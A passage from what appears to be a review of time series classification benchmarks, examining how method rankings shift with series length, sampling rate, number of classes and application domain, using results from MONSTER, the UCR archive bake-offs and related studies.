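The explanation fits FCN better than TempCNN, which doesn't average over the series. TempCNN's next layer connects to every position, so the network as a whole uses all the points. On AudioMNIST this connection needs $47{,}998 \times 64 \times 256$ weights, or about 786 million, which the network has to learn from fewer than 24,000 recordings. Each position also has its own weights, so what the network learns about a sound at one moment doesn't carry over to the same sound slightly later. The randomised trees in the same comparison share this second weakness, and they also did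 badly on audio even though they have access to every point.

Short filters can have a large receptive field. ROCKET, the random-filter method that O'Rourke and colleagues combined with TabPFN, uses filters with only 7, 9 or 11 weights but spaces the weights out along the series, which is called dilation. On a series of 4,000 points, a filter with nine weights can space them up to 499 points apart and span 3,993 points. Another convolutional method may therefore handle a series that is too long for FCN.

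### The same recordings at two lengths

MONSTER includes two versions of the AudioMNIST recordings, one with 47,998 points per recording and one reduced to 4,000. The versions differ in length but have the same speakers, classes and number of recordings. Saadatmand and colleagues report errors for 14 methods trained separately on each version. The table shows eight of these methods, with their ranks among all 14. MS4N is the team's own extension of S4D. GRU and LSTM are recurrent networks, which read a series one point at a time and update a memory.

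| Method | Error, 47,998 points | Rank | Error, 4,000 points | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvTran | 0.014 | 1 | 0.051 | 2 |
| MS4N | 0.018 | 2 | 0.048 | 1 |
| Hydra | 0.027 | 3 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| QUANT | 0.121 | 6 | 0.122 | 9 |
| H-InceptionTime | 0.211 | 10 | 0.074 | 6 |
| FCN | 0.896 | 12 | 0.880 | 13 |
| GRU | 0.900 | 13.5 | 0.055 | 3.5 |
| LSTM | 0.900 | 13.5 | 0.899 | 14 |

Guessing among ten digits gives an error of 0.9, so GRU learned nothing from the long version, yet it tied for third on the short one. Recurrent networks often struggle with long series because the signal that corrects their weights during training fades over many steps. H-InceptionTime's error was almost two thirds lower on the short version than on the long one. Its receptive field covers about 6 milliseconds of the long version and 73 milliseconds of the short one. FCN's receptive field covers only 3.5 milliseconds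 of even the short version, and its error stayed close to that of guessing. These results agree with the receptive-field explanation, but they come from a single set of recordings.

The three best methods made two to four times as many errors on the short version, probably because they were using frequencies above 2 kHz, which the shortening removed. ConvTran and MS4N swapped the top two places, but the gap between them was smaller than the variation between cross-validation folds in both versions.

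Only 17 of the 91 pairs of methods changed order when the series became twelve times shorter, and 14 of those involve GRU or H-InceptionTime. A user would have made the same choice between Hydra and QUANT at either length, but would have needed to know the length when considering GRU.

Even for the methods that failed, series length doesn't predict failure on other recordings. LSTM did no better than guessing on digits with 4,000 points, but its error was only 0.042 on FruitFlies, a set of wingbeat recordings with 5,000 points, where the best methods had 0.029. The task in CornellWhaleChallenge is to separate right whale calls from other noise, also in series of 4,000 points. FCN's average over the audio datasets implies an error of about 0.16 on it, almost the same as H-InceptionTime's 0.155. Very short shapes may be enough to detect many of the calls, whereas recognizing a spoken digit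 depends more on the order of its sounds.

Other speech experiments show that shortening can help some methods a lot. *Intra-domain and cross-domain transfer learning for time series data* (2022) found that its models did best on spoken words when the recordings were reduced from 16 to 8 kHz. One of them, a convolutional network called ConvNetQuake INGV, failed to converge at the original rate. Researchers often replace the waveform altogether with MFCC features, a few numbers that summarise the frequencies in each short slice of sound. *What Makes Convolutional Models Great on Long Sequence Modeling?* (2022) reports that a Transformer using such features reached 90.75% accuracy on ten words, against 93.96% for the state space model S4. It also notes that raw waveforms had no strong baseline apart from state space models. The choice of input can therefore determine which algorithms appear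 in a ranking.

More comparisons like the one on AudioMNIST would show whether its pattern is typical. *How does downsampling affect needle electromyography signals?* (2026) describes a suitable procedure for electrical recordings of muscles. The researchers shorten the same signals with several downsampling algorithms and by several factors, train a classification pipeline on each version, and rank the versions by accuracy. Running several learning algorithms on every version, instead of one pipeline, would show directly how much the ranking of learning algorithms depends on the sampling rate.

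### Changing the sampling rate after training

A sensor in use may sample at a different rate from the sensor that produced the training data. Researchers test how well a model handles this by training it on speech at 16 kHz and running it at 8 kHz without retraining. State space models suit this test because they describe how an internal state changes in continuous time, so the user only has to rescale the model's time step by the ratio of the two rates.

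The ranking can change even when the words and the duration of the recordings stay the same. *Simplified State Space Layers for Sequence Modeling* (2022) lists results for 35 spoken words at two sampling rates. Liquid-S4 leads S4-LegS at 16 kHz, with 96.78% accuracy against 96.08%, but trails it at 8 kHz, with 90.00% against 91.32%.

Part of the accuracy loss may come from aliasing. The test shortens the recordings by keeping every second point, so frequencies too high for the new rate show up as false lower ones. The model's own filters can cause aliasing too. *Reparameterized Multi-Resolution Convolutions for Long Sequence Modelling* (2024) describes filters built only from low frequencies, which avoid this and gave the best result at 8 kHz among the models compared. According to the same paper, dilated filters are unsuitable for a change of rate without retraining because they are not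 defined in continuous time. The values a model starts training from can also matter. In *Uncovering the Spectral Bias in Diagonal State Space Models* (2025), a new way of setting them raised accuracy at 8 kHz by 2 points over earlier methods. A ranking at the original rate is therefore weak evidence about models that have to work at another rate.

### Costs and input limits

Some methods are too slow to be practical on long series, whatever their accuracy. Dynamic time warping compares every point of one series with every point of another, which takes a million comparisons for series of 1,000 points and 2.3 billion for series of 47,998. Limiting how far the alignment can stretch reduces the number of comparisons. On StarLightCurves, Bagnall and colleagues found dynamic time warping to be about 1,500 times slower than Euclidean distance, and another elastic distance, TWE, to be more than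 10,000 times slower. But shortening those series from 1,024 to 128 points would cut the number of comparisons by a factor of 64, apparently with little loss of accuracy. A method that is too slow for a series as stored may therefore be practical once the series is shortened.

Standard attention also compares all pairs of points, so its computation increases by a factor of 144 from the short version of AudioMNIST to the long one. S4D's main computation grows in proportion to $L \log L$ for a series of length $L$, so it increases by a factor of about 16.

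Other methods have a fixed limit on their input. The version of TabPFN that O'Rourke and colleagues used is designed for at most 2,000 columns. When they gave it raw series, with each time point as a column, they used only 90 UCR datasets that fit within that limit. TabPFN averaged 84.7% accuracy on these, compared with 88.2% for ROCKET and 90.0% for HC2.

Even here, length was not the main problem. The series in ShapeletSim have only 500 points, a quarter of the limit. One class is pure noise, and the other is noise with a short triangular pulse at a random position. TabPFN scored about 50% on the raw values, no better than guessing, but nearly 100% on features from ROCKET's filters. The filters respond to the pulse wherever it occurs, while TabPFN has no built-in way to recognise the same shape in different columns.

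Some foundation models pretrained on time series resize every input to the same length, so recorded length is no longer a variable. *MantisV2* (Feofanov, Wen and colleagues, 2026) resizes each series to 512 points by default and divides it into 32 overlapping pieces. The 1,024-point and 128-point versions of StarLightCurves would be almost identical after this resizing. An AudioMNIST recording would shrink by a factor of 94 and lose everything above about 256 Hz. The harm from resizing can therefore range from none to severe, depending on the dataset.

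Feofanov and colleagues also tried several lengths for the same series. When a series is resized to 128 points, each piece draws on about 34% of it, and at 256 points about 19%. The same formula gives 11% at 512 points and 7% at 1,024. Combining the model's output for all four lengths raised accuracy on the UCR archive by 0.55% for MantisV2 and by 0.66% for Mantis+, which has an older architecture. Some of that gain may come from giving the final classifier four times as many features. Because the gain is small, 512 points seem to keep most of what these models can use on the average UCR dataset, but an average over 128 datasets could hide a larger gain on the few whose classes differ in fine detail.

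## Why rankings change with the number of classes

Class count affects learning more directly than series length does. An algorithm must learn more distinctions to choose among 30 labels than between two. However, the 2017 and 2024 comparisons found no consistent pattern by class count. One likely reason is that extra classes affect algorithms in several ways that can offset each other.

### Fewer examples of each class

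If 300 training examples are split evenly among the classes, an algorithm sees 150 examples of each class when there are two classes and only 10 when there are 30. If it estimates an average for each class, the standard error is about 3.9 times larger with 30 classes than with two. Keeping 150 examples per class with 30 classes would require 4,500 examples in total.

Having fewer examples per class hurts some methods much more than others. Quadratic discriminant analysis estimates, separately for each class, a matrix describing how the features vary together. With 20 features, that means estimating 210 numbers per class. If 300 training examples are split evenly between two classes, each class has 150, enough for a rough estimate. With 30 classes, each has only 10, and the standard version fails because it needs the inverse of a matrix that has none. Linear discriminant analysis estimates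 one matrix for all classes together, so it can still use all 300 examples. The quadratic method could therefore rank above the linear one on two-class problems and below it on 30-class problems with the same training-set size.

Grouping datasets by total training-set size hides how many training series each class has. Among the datasets that Middlehurst and colleagues added, GestureMidAirD1 has 208 training series in 26 classes, and DodgerLoopGame has 17 in two classes. Both have about eight series per class, but they fall into different training-size groups. AconityMINIPrinterLarge has two classes, like DodgerLoopGame, but about 1,200 series in each.

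One way to study class count is to merge the labels of a single dataset. *Data-Efficient Deep Learning* (2026) does this with motion-sensor recordings, using each dataset once as a two-class problem, such as moving versus staying still, and once with 4 to 33 activities. According to the paper, two-class performance levels off with fewer samples, while the training sets for the many-class versions contain up to 350,000 samples. But merging also removes the hardest distinctions, such as those between similar movements, so the number of examples per class explains only part of the difference.

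Merging classes does not necessarily change a ranking much. The UCR archive has two versions of a dataset of worm movements: Worms, with five classes, and WormsTwoClass, which only separates normal worms from mutants. BOSS, COTE and ST rank first, second and third on both versions in the accuracies that Bagnall and colleagues published for their nine best algorithms. Only four of the 36 pairs of algorithms change order between the two versions.

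### How methods handle more than two classes

The simplest extension is to build a separate model of each class and choose the class whose model gives the highest score. Quadratic discriminant analysis and naive Bayes work this way. Adding a class leaves the existing models unchanged, but each model is trained only on its own class's examples.

One-against-the-rest methods train a two-class model for each class. With 300 examples in 30 equal classes, each model has 10 positive examples and 290 negative ones. A model could reach 96.7% accuracy by always predicting "rest", so the method depends on comparing the scores of all 30 models.

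Neural networks usually predict all classes from one output layer. The earlier layers learn features from all 300 examples, and only the output layer grows with the number of classes. If that layer receives 128 features, each new class adds 129 weights. A decision tree also handles all classes together, but it needs at least 30 leaves to predict 30 labels, so its leaves hold at most 10 examples each on average.

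Nearest-neighbour classifiers need no extension to handle more than two classes, because they copy the label of the closest training example. This alone does not explain the changes in ranking, since MSM and BOSS both classify by nearest neighbour, yet MSM rose and BOSS fell in the 2017 ranking as class count increased. The kind of pattern that separates the classes may matter more, as two datasets with many classes suggest. The table gives accuracies on both from the 2017 comparison.

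| Dataset | Classes | COTE | ST | BOSS | EE | MSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiftyWords | 50 | 0.801 | 0.713 | 0.702 | 0.821 | 0.817 |
| NonInvasiveFetalECGThorax2 | 42 | 0.946 | 0.954 | 0.904 | 0.914 | 0.894 |

FiftyWords contains the outlines of handwritten words. Two words may differ by only one letter, at any position, so Bagnall and colleagues expected methods that compare whole series to do best, and EE and MSM did. In the second dataset, each series is one fetal heartbeat, and a short anomaly at a varying position can identify the class. This suits shapelets, and ST came first. The 2017 ranks for 13 or more classes therefore depend heavily on the kinds of data in that group's ten datasets.

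A method can also have a weakness that is worst when there are few classes. SAXVSM, another method in the 2017 study, turns series into short symbolic words and builds a profile of word frequencies for each class. It gives each word the weight

$$\log(1+tf)\,\log\!\left(\frac{c}{df}\right),$$

where $tf$ is how often the word occurs in the class, $c$ is the number of classes and $df$ is the number of classes in which the word occurs. In a two-class problem, any word that occurs in both classes has weight zero, even if it occurs a thousand times in one class and once in the other. Bagnall and colleagues note that mutant worms repeat unusual movements that a normal worm probably also makes at least once. SAXVSM would then ignore the very words that describe those movements. With 30 classes, a word found in two of them would still have a large weight.

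### Two shapelet methods with many classes

Bagnall and colleagues suggest a reason for the results of two shapelet methods. Learned shapelets (LS) starts from typical short segments of the training series and adjusts their shapes by gradient descent. At the same time, it fits a logistic regression for each class, using the distances from each series to the shapelets. With 100 shapelets, these regressions have 202 weights for two classes and 3,030 for 30 classes, though the number of training series may be the same.

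LS did poorly on problems with many classes. Bagnall and colleagues considered whether small training sets were the cause, because gradient descent is sensitive to them, but their results pointed more strongly to class count. LS also occasionally settled on a very poor solution, which lowered its average. Some of its weakness with many classes may come from how Bagnall and colleagues implemented or tuned it. Their version was about 1% less accurate than the published results, and they could not rule out remaining bugs. They also tuned LS, like some other algorithms, on samples of the largest datasets, including the fetal heartbeat data with 42 classes.

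ST searches the training data for the segments that best separate the classes, keeps a fixed number of them, and describes each series by its distances to those segments. If it kept the best segments overall, a few easily recognised classes could supply most of them. The version in the 2017 study therefore scores each segment by how well it separates one class from all the others, and keeps the same number for every class. It keeps ten segments per training series in total, so 300 series give 3,000 segments, which is 1,500 per class with two classes and 100 per class with 30.

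Bagnall and colleagues call an equal share "a fairly crude control mechanism". A class with one unmistakable pattern may need only a few segments but still gets 100, while a class that is hard to recognise might need several hundred. They think this probably explains why ST's rank worsened with more classes, but they did not test this by changing the shares. RDST, which uses random shapelets, improved with more classes. This fits their explanation, but the two methods differ in many other ways.

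### Chance level, rare classes and the choice of score

Guessing gives 50% accuracy with two equally common classes and 3.3% with 30. On any one dataset, this doesn't affect the order of the algorithms, but it can affect an average over datasets. Suppose A has an accuracy of 0.80 on a two-class problem and 0.60 on a 30-class problem, while B has 0.70 and 0.72. B has the higher mean accuracy, 0.71 against 0.70. Now rescale each result so that guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1:

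$$\frac{\text{accuracy} - 1/k}{1 - 1/k}.$$

A then averages 0.59 and B averages 0.56, so A leads. Guessing on a two-class problem already gives an accuracy of 0.5, so algorithms can differ over only the upper half of the scale, and these problems influence mean accuracy less. Averaging ranks instead of accuracies avoids this.

Converting scores to ranks doesn't remove the effect of unequal class sizes, because the order of the methods can depend on which score is used. Accuracy weights each class by its number of test examples, while balanced accuracy is the mean of the accuracies within each class. Suppose a test set has 90 examples of a common class and 10 of a rare one. Method A labels everything as common, so its accuracy is 90% and its balanced accuracy is 50%. Method B correctly labels 80 of the common examples and 8 of the rare ones, so it ranks below A on accuracy (88%) but above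 it on balanced accuracy (84%).

A dataset with more classes can have more rare ones, so the choice of score can matter more. Middlehurst and colleagues rank algorithms mainly by accuracy and use balanced accuracy to check whether an algorithm has trouble with classes of unequal size. Balanced accuracy is more useful to someone who needs to recognise rare faults, while plain accuracy is better if all errors are equally serious and the classes will be about as common in use as in the test data.

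### Changing the class count within one source

Zheng, Achanta and Benjamini (2018), in *Extrapolating Expected Accuracies for Large Multi-Class Problems*, derived a formula that isolates the effect of having more labels to choose from. It assumes that the classes are a random sample from a large population and that the classifier learns a separate score for each class. For a given test example, let $u$ be the probability that the correct class scores higher than one randomly chosen wrong class. With $k$ classes there are $k-1$ wrong ones, and the correct class scores higher than all of them with probability $u^{k-1}$. The expected accuracy is the average over test examples,

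$$E\big[u^{k-1}\big].$$

Two classifiers can swap ranks under this formula even though neither changes. Suppose A has $u = 0.99$ for every example, while B has $u = 1$ for 90% of examples and $u = 0.5$ for the other 10%.

| Classes | Accuracy of A | Accuracy of B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.990 | 0.950 |
| 5 | 0.961 | 0.906 |
| 11 | 0.904 | 0.900 |
| 30 | 0.747 | 0.900 |
| 100 | 0.370 | 0.900 |

Algorithm A has a small chance of confusing the correct class with any given wrong one, so its errors add up as the number of classes grows. Algorithm B fails completely on a few examples but is reliable on the rest, so adding classes adds few errors, and B overtakes A at 12 classes.

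In the paper's experiment with real classifiers, the ranking did not change. Zheng and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise printed Telugu characters, with 50 training examples of each character. They also tried two methods of forecasting the accuracies for 400 characters from data on 20. One fits a curve to the accuracies on smaller sets of classes. The other estimates $u$ for each test example by smoothing the scores of the wrong classes, then raises $u$ to the power $k-1$.

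| Classifier | Accuracy, 100 classes | Accuracy, 400 classes | Curve forecast for 400 | Smoothing forecast for 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional network | 99.1% | 98.6% | 96.1% | 49.0% |
| Logistic regression | 84.9% | 71.1% | 88.2% | 74.7% |
| Support vector machine | 75.8% | 54.5% | 67.3% | 51.6% |

The network's lead over logistic regression grew from 14 to 28 points. But with 50 examples per character, going from 100 to 400 characters also increased the training set from 5,000 to 20,000 examples, which probably helped the network learn better shared features. The formula is only approximate for the three classifiers because none of them learns its scores separately for each class.

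Both versions of the smoothing forecast, which used different amounts of smoothing, ranked the best classifier last. A tiny error in $u$ has a large effect at 400 classes, where an estimate of 0.998 instead of 1 lowers the predicted accuracy to 45%. The curve forecast got the order right but overestimated logistic regression's accuracy by 17 points. All the forecasts gave the correct order when they started from 100 classes instead of 20. A test on a few classes is therefore a poor basis for predicting the ranking on twenty times as many.

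Researchers usually compare image networks on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, but many applications have fewer than ten. In *Few-Class Arena*, Cao, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained five sizes of ResNet on random subsets of between 2 and 1,000 ImageNet classes, with five subsets at each class count. Larger networks were more accurate with many classes, but they were no longer reliably better with fewer than about ten. A user with so few classes who chose the largest network because of its ImageNet ranking could use more computing without gaining accuracy.

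The number of classes may not be the only cause of the ranking changes, because the amount of data changed too. ImageNet has roughly 1,300 training images per class, so a network trained on two classes used about 2,600 images instead of the full 1.3 million. The two-class problems were also easy, with most accuracies close to 100%, which left less room for differences between networks.

The same paper compares convolutional networks (ResNet18 and ResNet50), a large Transformer (ViT-B) and a network that combines the two designs (MobileViT-S) on CIFAR100, a dataset of small images in 100 classes.

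| Training | ResNet18 | ResNet50 | MobileViT-S | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 classes | 76.11% | 73.71% | 73.83% | 32.54% |
| 4 classes | 90.65% | 90.15% | 89.45% | 85.40% |
| 2 classes | 96.30% | 95.30% | 95.50% | 95.90% |
| 2 classes, starting from a pretrained network | 87.90% | 93.70% | 90.50% | 95.20% |

ViT-B is more than 40 points behind the other networks with 100 classes, but this gap disappears with two classes. It ranks second in the two-class row, though the exact order there means little because the four networks are within one point of each other.

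The last row shows that the training procedure can matter as much as the class count. ResNet18 is first when trained from scratch on two classes and last when it starts from a pretrained network. However, ViT-B was pretrained differently and much more broadly than the other three, so that row does not compare the network designs fairly.

Cao and colleagues also took networks trained on all 100 classes and tested them on images from just two. ViT-B's accuracy was 40.8%, less than the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, so it was evidently still choosing among all 100. We can learn little from these tests about a real two-class application, where a user would restrict the network to the two possible answers.

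The similarity of the classes may be a better guide than their number. Cao and colleagues used features from general-purpose image networks to calculate how well separated the classes in each ImageNet subset were. This measure correlated at about 0.9 with the best accuracy of ResNets trained on the same subset. Part of that correlation must come from class count, because the subsets ranged from 2 to 100 classes and larger sets tend to contain more similar pairs. *Efficient Neural Network Model Selection for Few-Class Application Datasets* (Cao, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) reports that comparing models and datasets with a measure of this kind is 6 to 29 times faster than repeated training and testing.

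These experiments used images and printed characters, so they are only indirect evidence about HC2, MR-Hydra and other time series methods. Researchers could test these methods directly on the fetal heartbeat data by drawing random sets of 2, 5, 10 and 20 of its 42 classes and training every method twice on each set, once with a fixed number of series per class and once with a fixed total. Comparing the results would show how much of any change in ranking comes from having less data per class.

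### Methods with a maximum number of classes

Some methods cannot run above a certain class count. A network with ten outputs cannot give a probability for an eleventh label. This seriously restricts tabular foundation models, because their users don't retrain them and so cannot add an output. Users can instead divide the problem into smaller ones with at most ten labels each and combine the answers, but this takes more computation and adds another source of error.

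A benchmark's ranking can depend on how it treats datasets with more classes than a method can handle. The RocketPFN study used a version of TabPFN limited to ten classes, which excluded 25 of the 128 UCR datasets. If a method with this limit came first among eight algorithms on all the other 103, its average rank would be 1.00 with the 25 datasets left out and 2.37 with them counted as last places. Leaving them out is reasonable for a reader whose problem has five classes, but it makes the rank irrelevant to one with 20 classes.

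Newer versions have removed the ten-class limit. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) lists many-class problems among those that TabPFN-3 and TabPFN-3.5 support, and describes a separate many-class decoder, which turns the network's internal results into class probabilities. The decoder stores a key for each training row, which suggests that it compares a new row with the training rows and gives more weight to the labels of similar ones. A decoder that works this way, like a nearest-neighbour classifier, doesn't need a separate output for each class. The model still represents each training label by a learned vector, so it may have a higher limit on the number of classes.

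TabPFN-3.5 ranks first on several large benchmarks, including one with 300 tables, but an overall rank does not show how well it handles many classes. Prior Labs trained it on artificial tables, and its accuracy on problems with 50 classes probably depends on how many of those tables had 50 classes.

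## Why a top-ranked method can lose in a new application domain

A ranking that holds at every length and sample size may still fail on a kind of data that is rare in the benchmark. A dataset's application domain is harder to quantify than its length, sample size or class count, but both bake-offs report results by problem type, so we can check how much the ranking changes between domains.

### Where the classes differ

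Bagnall and colleagues sorted their 85 datasets into seven problem types and recorded which family of algorithms had the most accurate member on each dataset. The table shows their percentages as numbers of datasets.

| Problem type | Datasets | COTE | Pattern counts | Elastic distances | Intervals | Shapelets | Methods that ignore order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image outlines | 29 | 6 | 5 | 7 | 0 | 5 | 6 |
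| Sensor readings | 18 | 7 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Motion capture | 14 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Spectrographs | 7 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Electric devices | 6 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| ECG (heart recordings) | 6 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Simulated | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The last column covers general-purpose classifiers such as rotation forest and support vector machines, which treat each point in a series as a separate feature and ignore the order of the points. They performed best on all seven spectrograph datasets. A spectrograph measures light at each wavelength, so the 300th point represents the same wavelength in every series. The series therefore need no alignment, and a method that searches for a pattern anywhere in a series discards useful information about where the pattern occurs.

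In heart recordings and electricity use, the telling pattern is usually a short stretch that can occur almost anywhere. This suits shapelet methods, which won half of the ECG datasets and half of the electric-device datasets, but only 18 of all 85. (The paper's text gives their overall share as 26%, which is actually COTE's share in its table.)

Counting wins ignores near misses and favours families with many members over COTE, which is a single algorithm. Nine of the study's 37 classifiers were general-purpose. Luck, even with that advantage, could hardly explain seven wins out of seven, but it could well explain three out of six.

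Middlehurst and colleagues published average ranks by problem type, which also take account of near misses. The table shows seven of their eight finalists.

| Problem type | HC2 | MR-Hydra | RDST | QUANT | H-InceptionTime | WEASEL 2.0 | Proximity Forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electric devices | 2.42 | 2.83 | 4.17 | 3.88 | 3.96 | 6.00 | 7.33 |
| ECG | 2.14 | 2.43 | 4.29 | 5.00 | 4.57 | 4.43 | 7.43 |
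| Human activity | 2.90 | 2.40 | 3.26 | 5.93 | 4.19 | 4.81 | 5.76 |
| Image outlines | 3.52 | 3.09 | 3.98 | 4.74 | 4.33 | 3.86 | 6.50 |
| Motion | 3.22 | 4.33 | 4.67 | 2.33 | 6.11 | 4.44 | 5.78 |
| Sensor readings | 3.60 | 3.54 | 4.69 | 5.27 | 5.38 | 3.83 | 4.79 |
| Simulated | 2.61 | 3.50 | 4.56 | 3.78 | 4.44 | 5.00 | 6.67 |
| Spectrographs | 2.38 | 3.79 | 5.29 | 6.17 | 5.62 | 4.00 | 3.92 |

QUANT had the sixth-best mean accuracy over the 112 older datasets, but it ranks first on motion data and last on spectrographs. Proximity Forest, the weakest finalist overall, ranks third on spectrographs.

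The problem-type labels are a limited guide to how a method will rank. QUANT is first on motion but seventh on human activity, which is also mostly movement data. The motion averages are consistent with a group of nine datasets, but the study's list of new datasets labels ten gesture problems alone as motion, so it is unclear how the two types were separated. With only nine datasets, QUANT's lead over HC2 on motion could also easily be due to chance.

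Spectrograph problems also differ from one another. QUANT summarises fixed intervals of the series, which should suit data where position matters. Middlehurst and colleagues illustrate interval-based methods with a spectrograph problem, measuring how much ethanol a bottle of alcohol contains. The useful signal is in the near infrared, while the bottle's shape, colour and label interfere with the visible range. When a reviewer pointed out that QUANT came last on spectrographs, Middlehurst and colleagues replied that it does well on this dataset, with 82.7% accuracy against 81.6% for HC2 and 72.1% for MR-Hydra. A user with spectra would therefore learn more from knowing where in the spectrum the classes differ than from the average for all spectrographs.

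The best argument for relying on the overall ranking is that the same two methods lead in almost every problem type. HC2 is first or second in all eight, and never more than 0.89 of a place behind the best finalist. MR-Hydra is first or second in seven and third on motion. HC2 combines classifiers based on shapelets, intervals, word counts and convolutions, so at least one of them is likely to suit a new problem. But these results compare HC2 only with the other seven finalists. None of those is a general-purpose classifier that ignores the order of the values, so the 2024 study did not retest the clearest case from 2017, in which COTE, a similar combination, did not win on any spectrograph dataset.

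### What an average over unlike tasks rewards

Suppose a benchmark compares four methods on equal numbers of datasets from three domains. Three are specialists, each ranking first in its own domain and averaging 3.5 in the other two. The fourth ranks second in every domain, so its average rank is 2.00, while each specialist averages $(1+3.5+3.5)/3 = 2.67$. The fourth method ranks first overall, but anyone who knows which domain their data come from would do better with that domain's specialist.

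Dempster and colleagues think that time series research favours methods with a low average error across many domains, "without necessarily any good reason". They argue that someone with brain recordings should instead prefer a method that has done well on brain recordings. They give TempCNN and ConvTran as examples of specialised designs. TempCNN's short filters suit the short series that satellites produce, and because it keeps track of position, it can use the time of year at which a field changes to identify the crop. ConvTran relates the channels of a recording to each other, which helps with brain recordings but not with single-channel data.

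In the 2017 results, the standard deviation of COTE's rank across the 85 datasets was 3.81, compared with 5.79 to 9.84 for the next eight algorithms and the two benchmark classifiers. Rotation forest's rank varied the most. It came last of all 37 classifiers on at least one dataset, even though its family won every spectrograph problem. COTE was the outright winner on only 22 datasets. The overall average also depends on the mix of datasets, and the 29 image-outline problems had almost five times as much influence on it as the six ECG problems.

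Choosing a method by domain requires enough datasets from that domain. MONSTER has four datasets of brain recordings, and two of them, DreamerA and DreamerV, have the same number of series, length and number of channels, so they probably share their recordings. A ranking based on these four could easily be less reliable than the overall one. A method that does well overall can also be the best for particular problem types, and HC2 ranks first in four of the eight. Middlehurst and colleagues recommend HC2 and MR-Hydra only as a starting point "in the absence of any prior information", which is compatible with preferring a specialist method when there is good evidence for one.

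Dempster and colleagues support their argument with the no free lunch theorem, which they take to suggest that the average performance of all methods should converge as a benchmark grows. But the theorem, which David Wolpert proved in the 1990s, covers only an average over every possible way of labelling the inputs.

A small case contains the whole proof. Suppose there are eight possible inputs and two labels, and the training set gives the labels of five inputs. The remaining three can have $2^3 = 8$ combinations of labels, all consistent with the training data. Whatever an algorithm predicts for one of these inputs, it is right in four combinations and wrong in the other four. Averaged over all eight, every algorithm labels exactly half of the unseen inputs correctly. More generally, let $F$ be the set of all labellings of a finite set of inputs with $k$ labels and no noise. For any algorithm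 $A$,

$$\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{f \in F} \text{accuracy}(A, f) = \frac{1}{k},$$

where accuracy covers only inputs outside the training set.

This result gives every labelling equal weight, and almost all labellings have no pattern. For example, 100 inputs arranged in a line can each be given one of two labels in about $1.3 \times 10^{30}$ ways, but the label changes three times or fewer along the line in only 323,600 of these. Real problems are much more like those few because similar inputs tend to have the same label, just as similar heartbeats tend to have the same diagnosis.

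Under the no-free-lunch theorem, adding datasets would make the average accuracy of all methods converge only if researchers drew the new datasets evenly from all possible labellings. They don't, and large differences remain. Over 112 datasets, HC2 is on average 13.5 percentage points more accurate than a nearest-neighbour classifier with dynamic time warping. The theorem implies that no algorithm beats another on every conceivable problem, but it doesn't show whether the problems on which HC2 would lose occur in practice.

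### Developing a method on the datasets that rank it

Developers can fit a method to a benchmark without training on any test examples, by repeatedly trying changes and keeping those that improve average accuracy on the collection. Suppose ten versions of a method are equally good, but their average accuracies vary by chance with a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points. The best of the ten will look about 0.46 points better than it is, and this advantage will disappear on new datasets. HC2's mean lead over MR-Hydra on the established datasets is only 0.74 points, and HC2's designers had judged every improvement to the HIVE-COTE family on those datasets for more than five years.

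Middlehurst and colleagues criticise deep learning studies that select on test data more directly, by training a network for many rounds and reporting the result from the round with the best test accuracy. They reran the LSTM-FCN network, whose designers had used test data to choose the final model and adjusted the network's size by hand for each dataset. Without those advantages, LSTM-FCN ranked below ResNet, an older network.

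The researchers compared the finalists on the 30 datasets they had added, to check for a subtler bias in their own ranking. MR-Hydra beat HC2 on 16 datasets and lost on 14, with a mean accuracy of 82.4% against 81.8%. They suggest that HC2 may have lost its lead because there were fewer datasets, because of the nature of those datasets, or because of a bias built into the design of the algorithms, but they don't choose between these explanations.

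With this few datasets, chance could easily explain why HC2 did worse on the new ones. The study concludes that HC2 is significantly better on the 112 established datasets, but its pairwise test gives p = 0.10 there, which is not a clear lead, and p = 0.45 on the new ones. Excluding ties, HC2's share of wins fell from 56% to 47% on the new datasets, a change of only 0.9 standard errors.

The accuracies for each new dataset help separate the other two explanations. In the published table, HC2's results for three datasets (PLAID, PhoneHeartbeatSound and PickupGestureWiimoteZ) appear to be in a different order from MR-Hydra's. Matching the order reproduces the published 16 wins to 14 and gives the following breakdown.

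| Datasets | Number | HC2 wins | MR-Hydra wins | HC2's mean lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Established | 112 | 59 | 46 | 0.74 |
| Entirely new to the archive | 11 | 6 | 5 | 0.32 |
| Already in the archive, with unequal lengths or missing values | 15 | 7 | 8 | −0.48 |
| Former regression problems | 4 | 1 | 3 | −4.20 |

HC2 was slightly ahead on the eleven entirely new datasets, where it should have lost the most ground if tuning to the archive were the main reason for its defeat. About four fifths of MR-Hydra's lead in total accuracy comes from the four former regression problems. Three of these are versions of the same flood-modelling task, and all four are the datasets that the study's correction page covers. This suggests that the nature of the datasets was the main reason, although eleven new datasets are too few to rule out a small design bias.

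The change of datasets affected other finalists more. By mean accuracy, H-InceptionTime fell from fourth to last and FreshPRINCE rose from seventh to third. Nine of the 28 pairs of finalists changed order, and seven of those nine included H-InceptionTime or FreshPRINCE. Among the new datasets that were not former regression problems, H-InceptionTime was still the most accurate finalist on six, but it was the least accurate on nine. Middlehurst and colleagues had already seen this wide spread in its results on the older datasets.

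One reviewer suggested that most of the apparent progress in time series classification might come from overfitting to the archive. The reviewer wrote that nearly everyone who classifies time series to solve a real problem uses a simple nearest-neighbour method. Bagnall replied that it is hard to overfit such a large and varied collection unless test data leak into training, and that practitioners tend to stay with the methods they know. The reviewer answered that perhaps practitioners stay with these methods because they work.

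The new datasets support Bagnall on this point. MR-Hydra's mean lead over nearest neighbours with dynamic time warping was 12.8 points on the established datasets and 12.6 on the new ones. HC2 also kept most of its lead, which fell from 13.5 points to 11.9. However, 16 of the new datasets contain padding made of random noise around the series mean, which may harm dynamic time warping more than the other methods because it compares whole series. Even so, tuning to the archive could plausibly reverse the order of two methods less than a point apart, but it does not seem to have created the large gap between modern methods and dynamic time warping.

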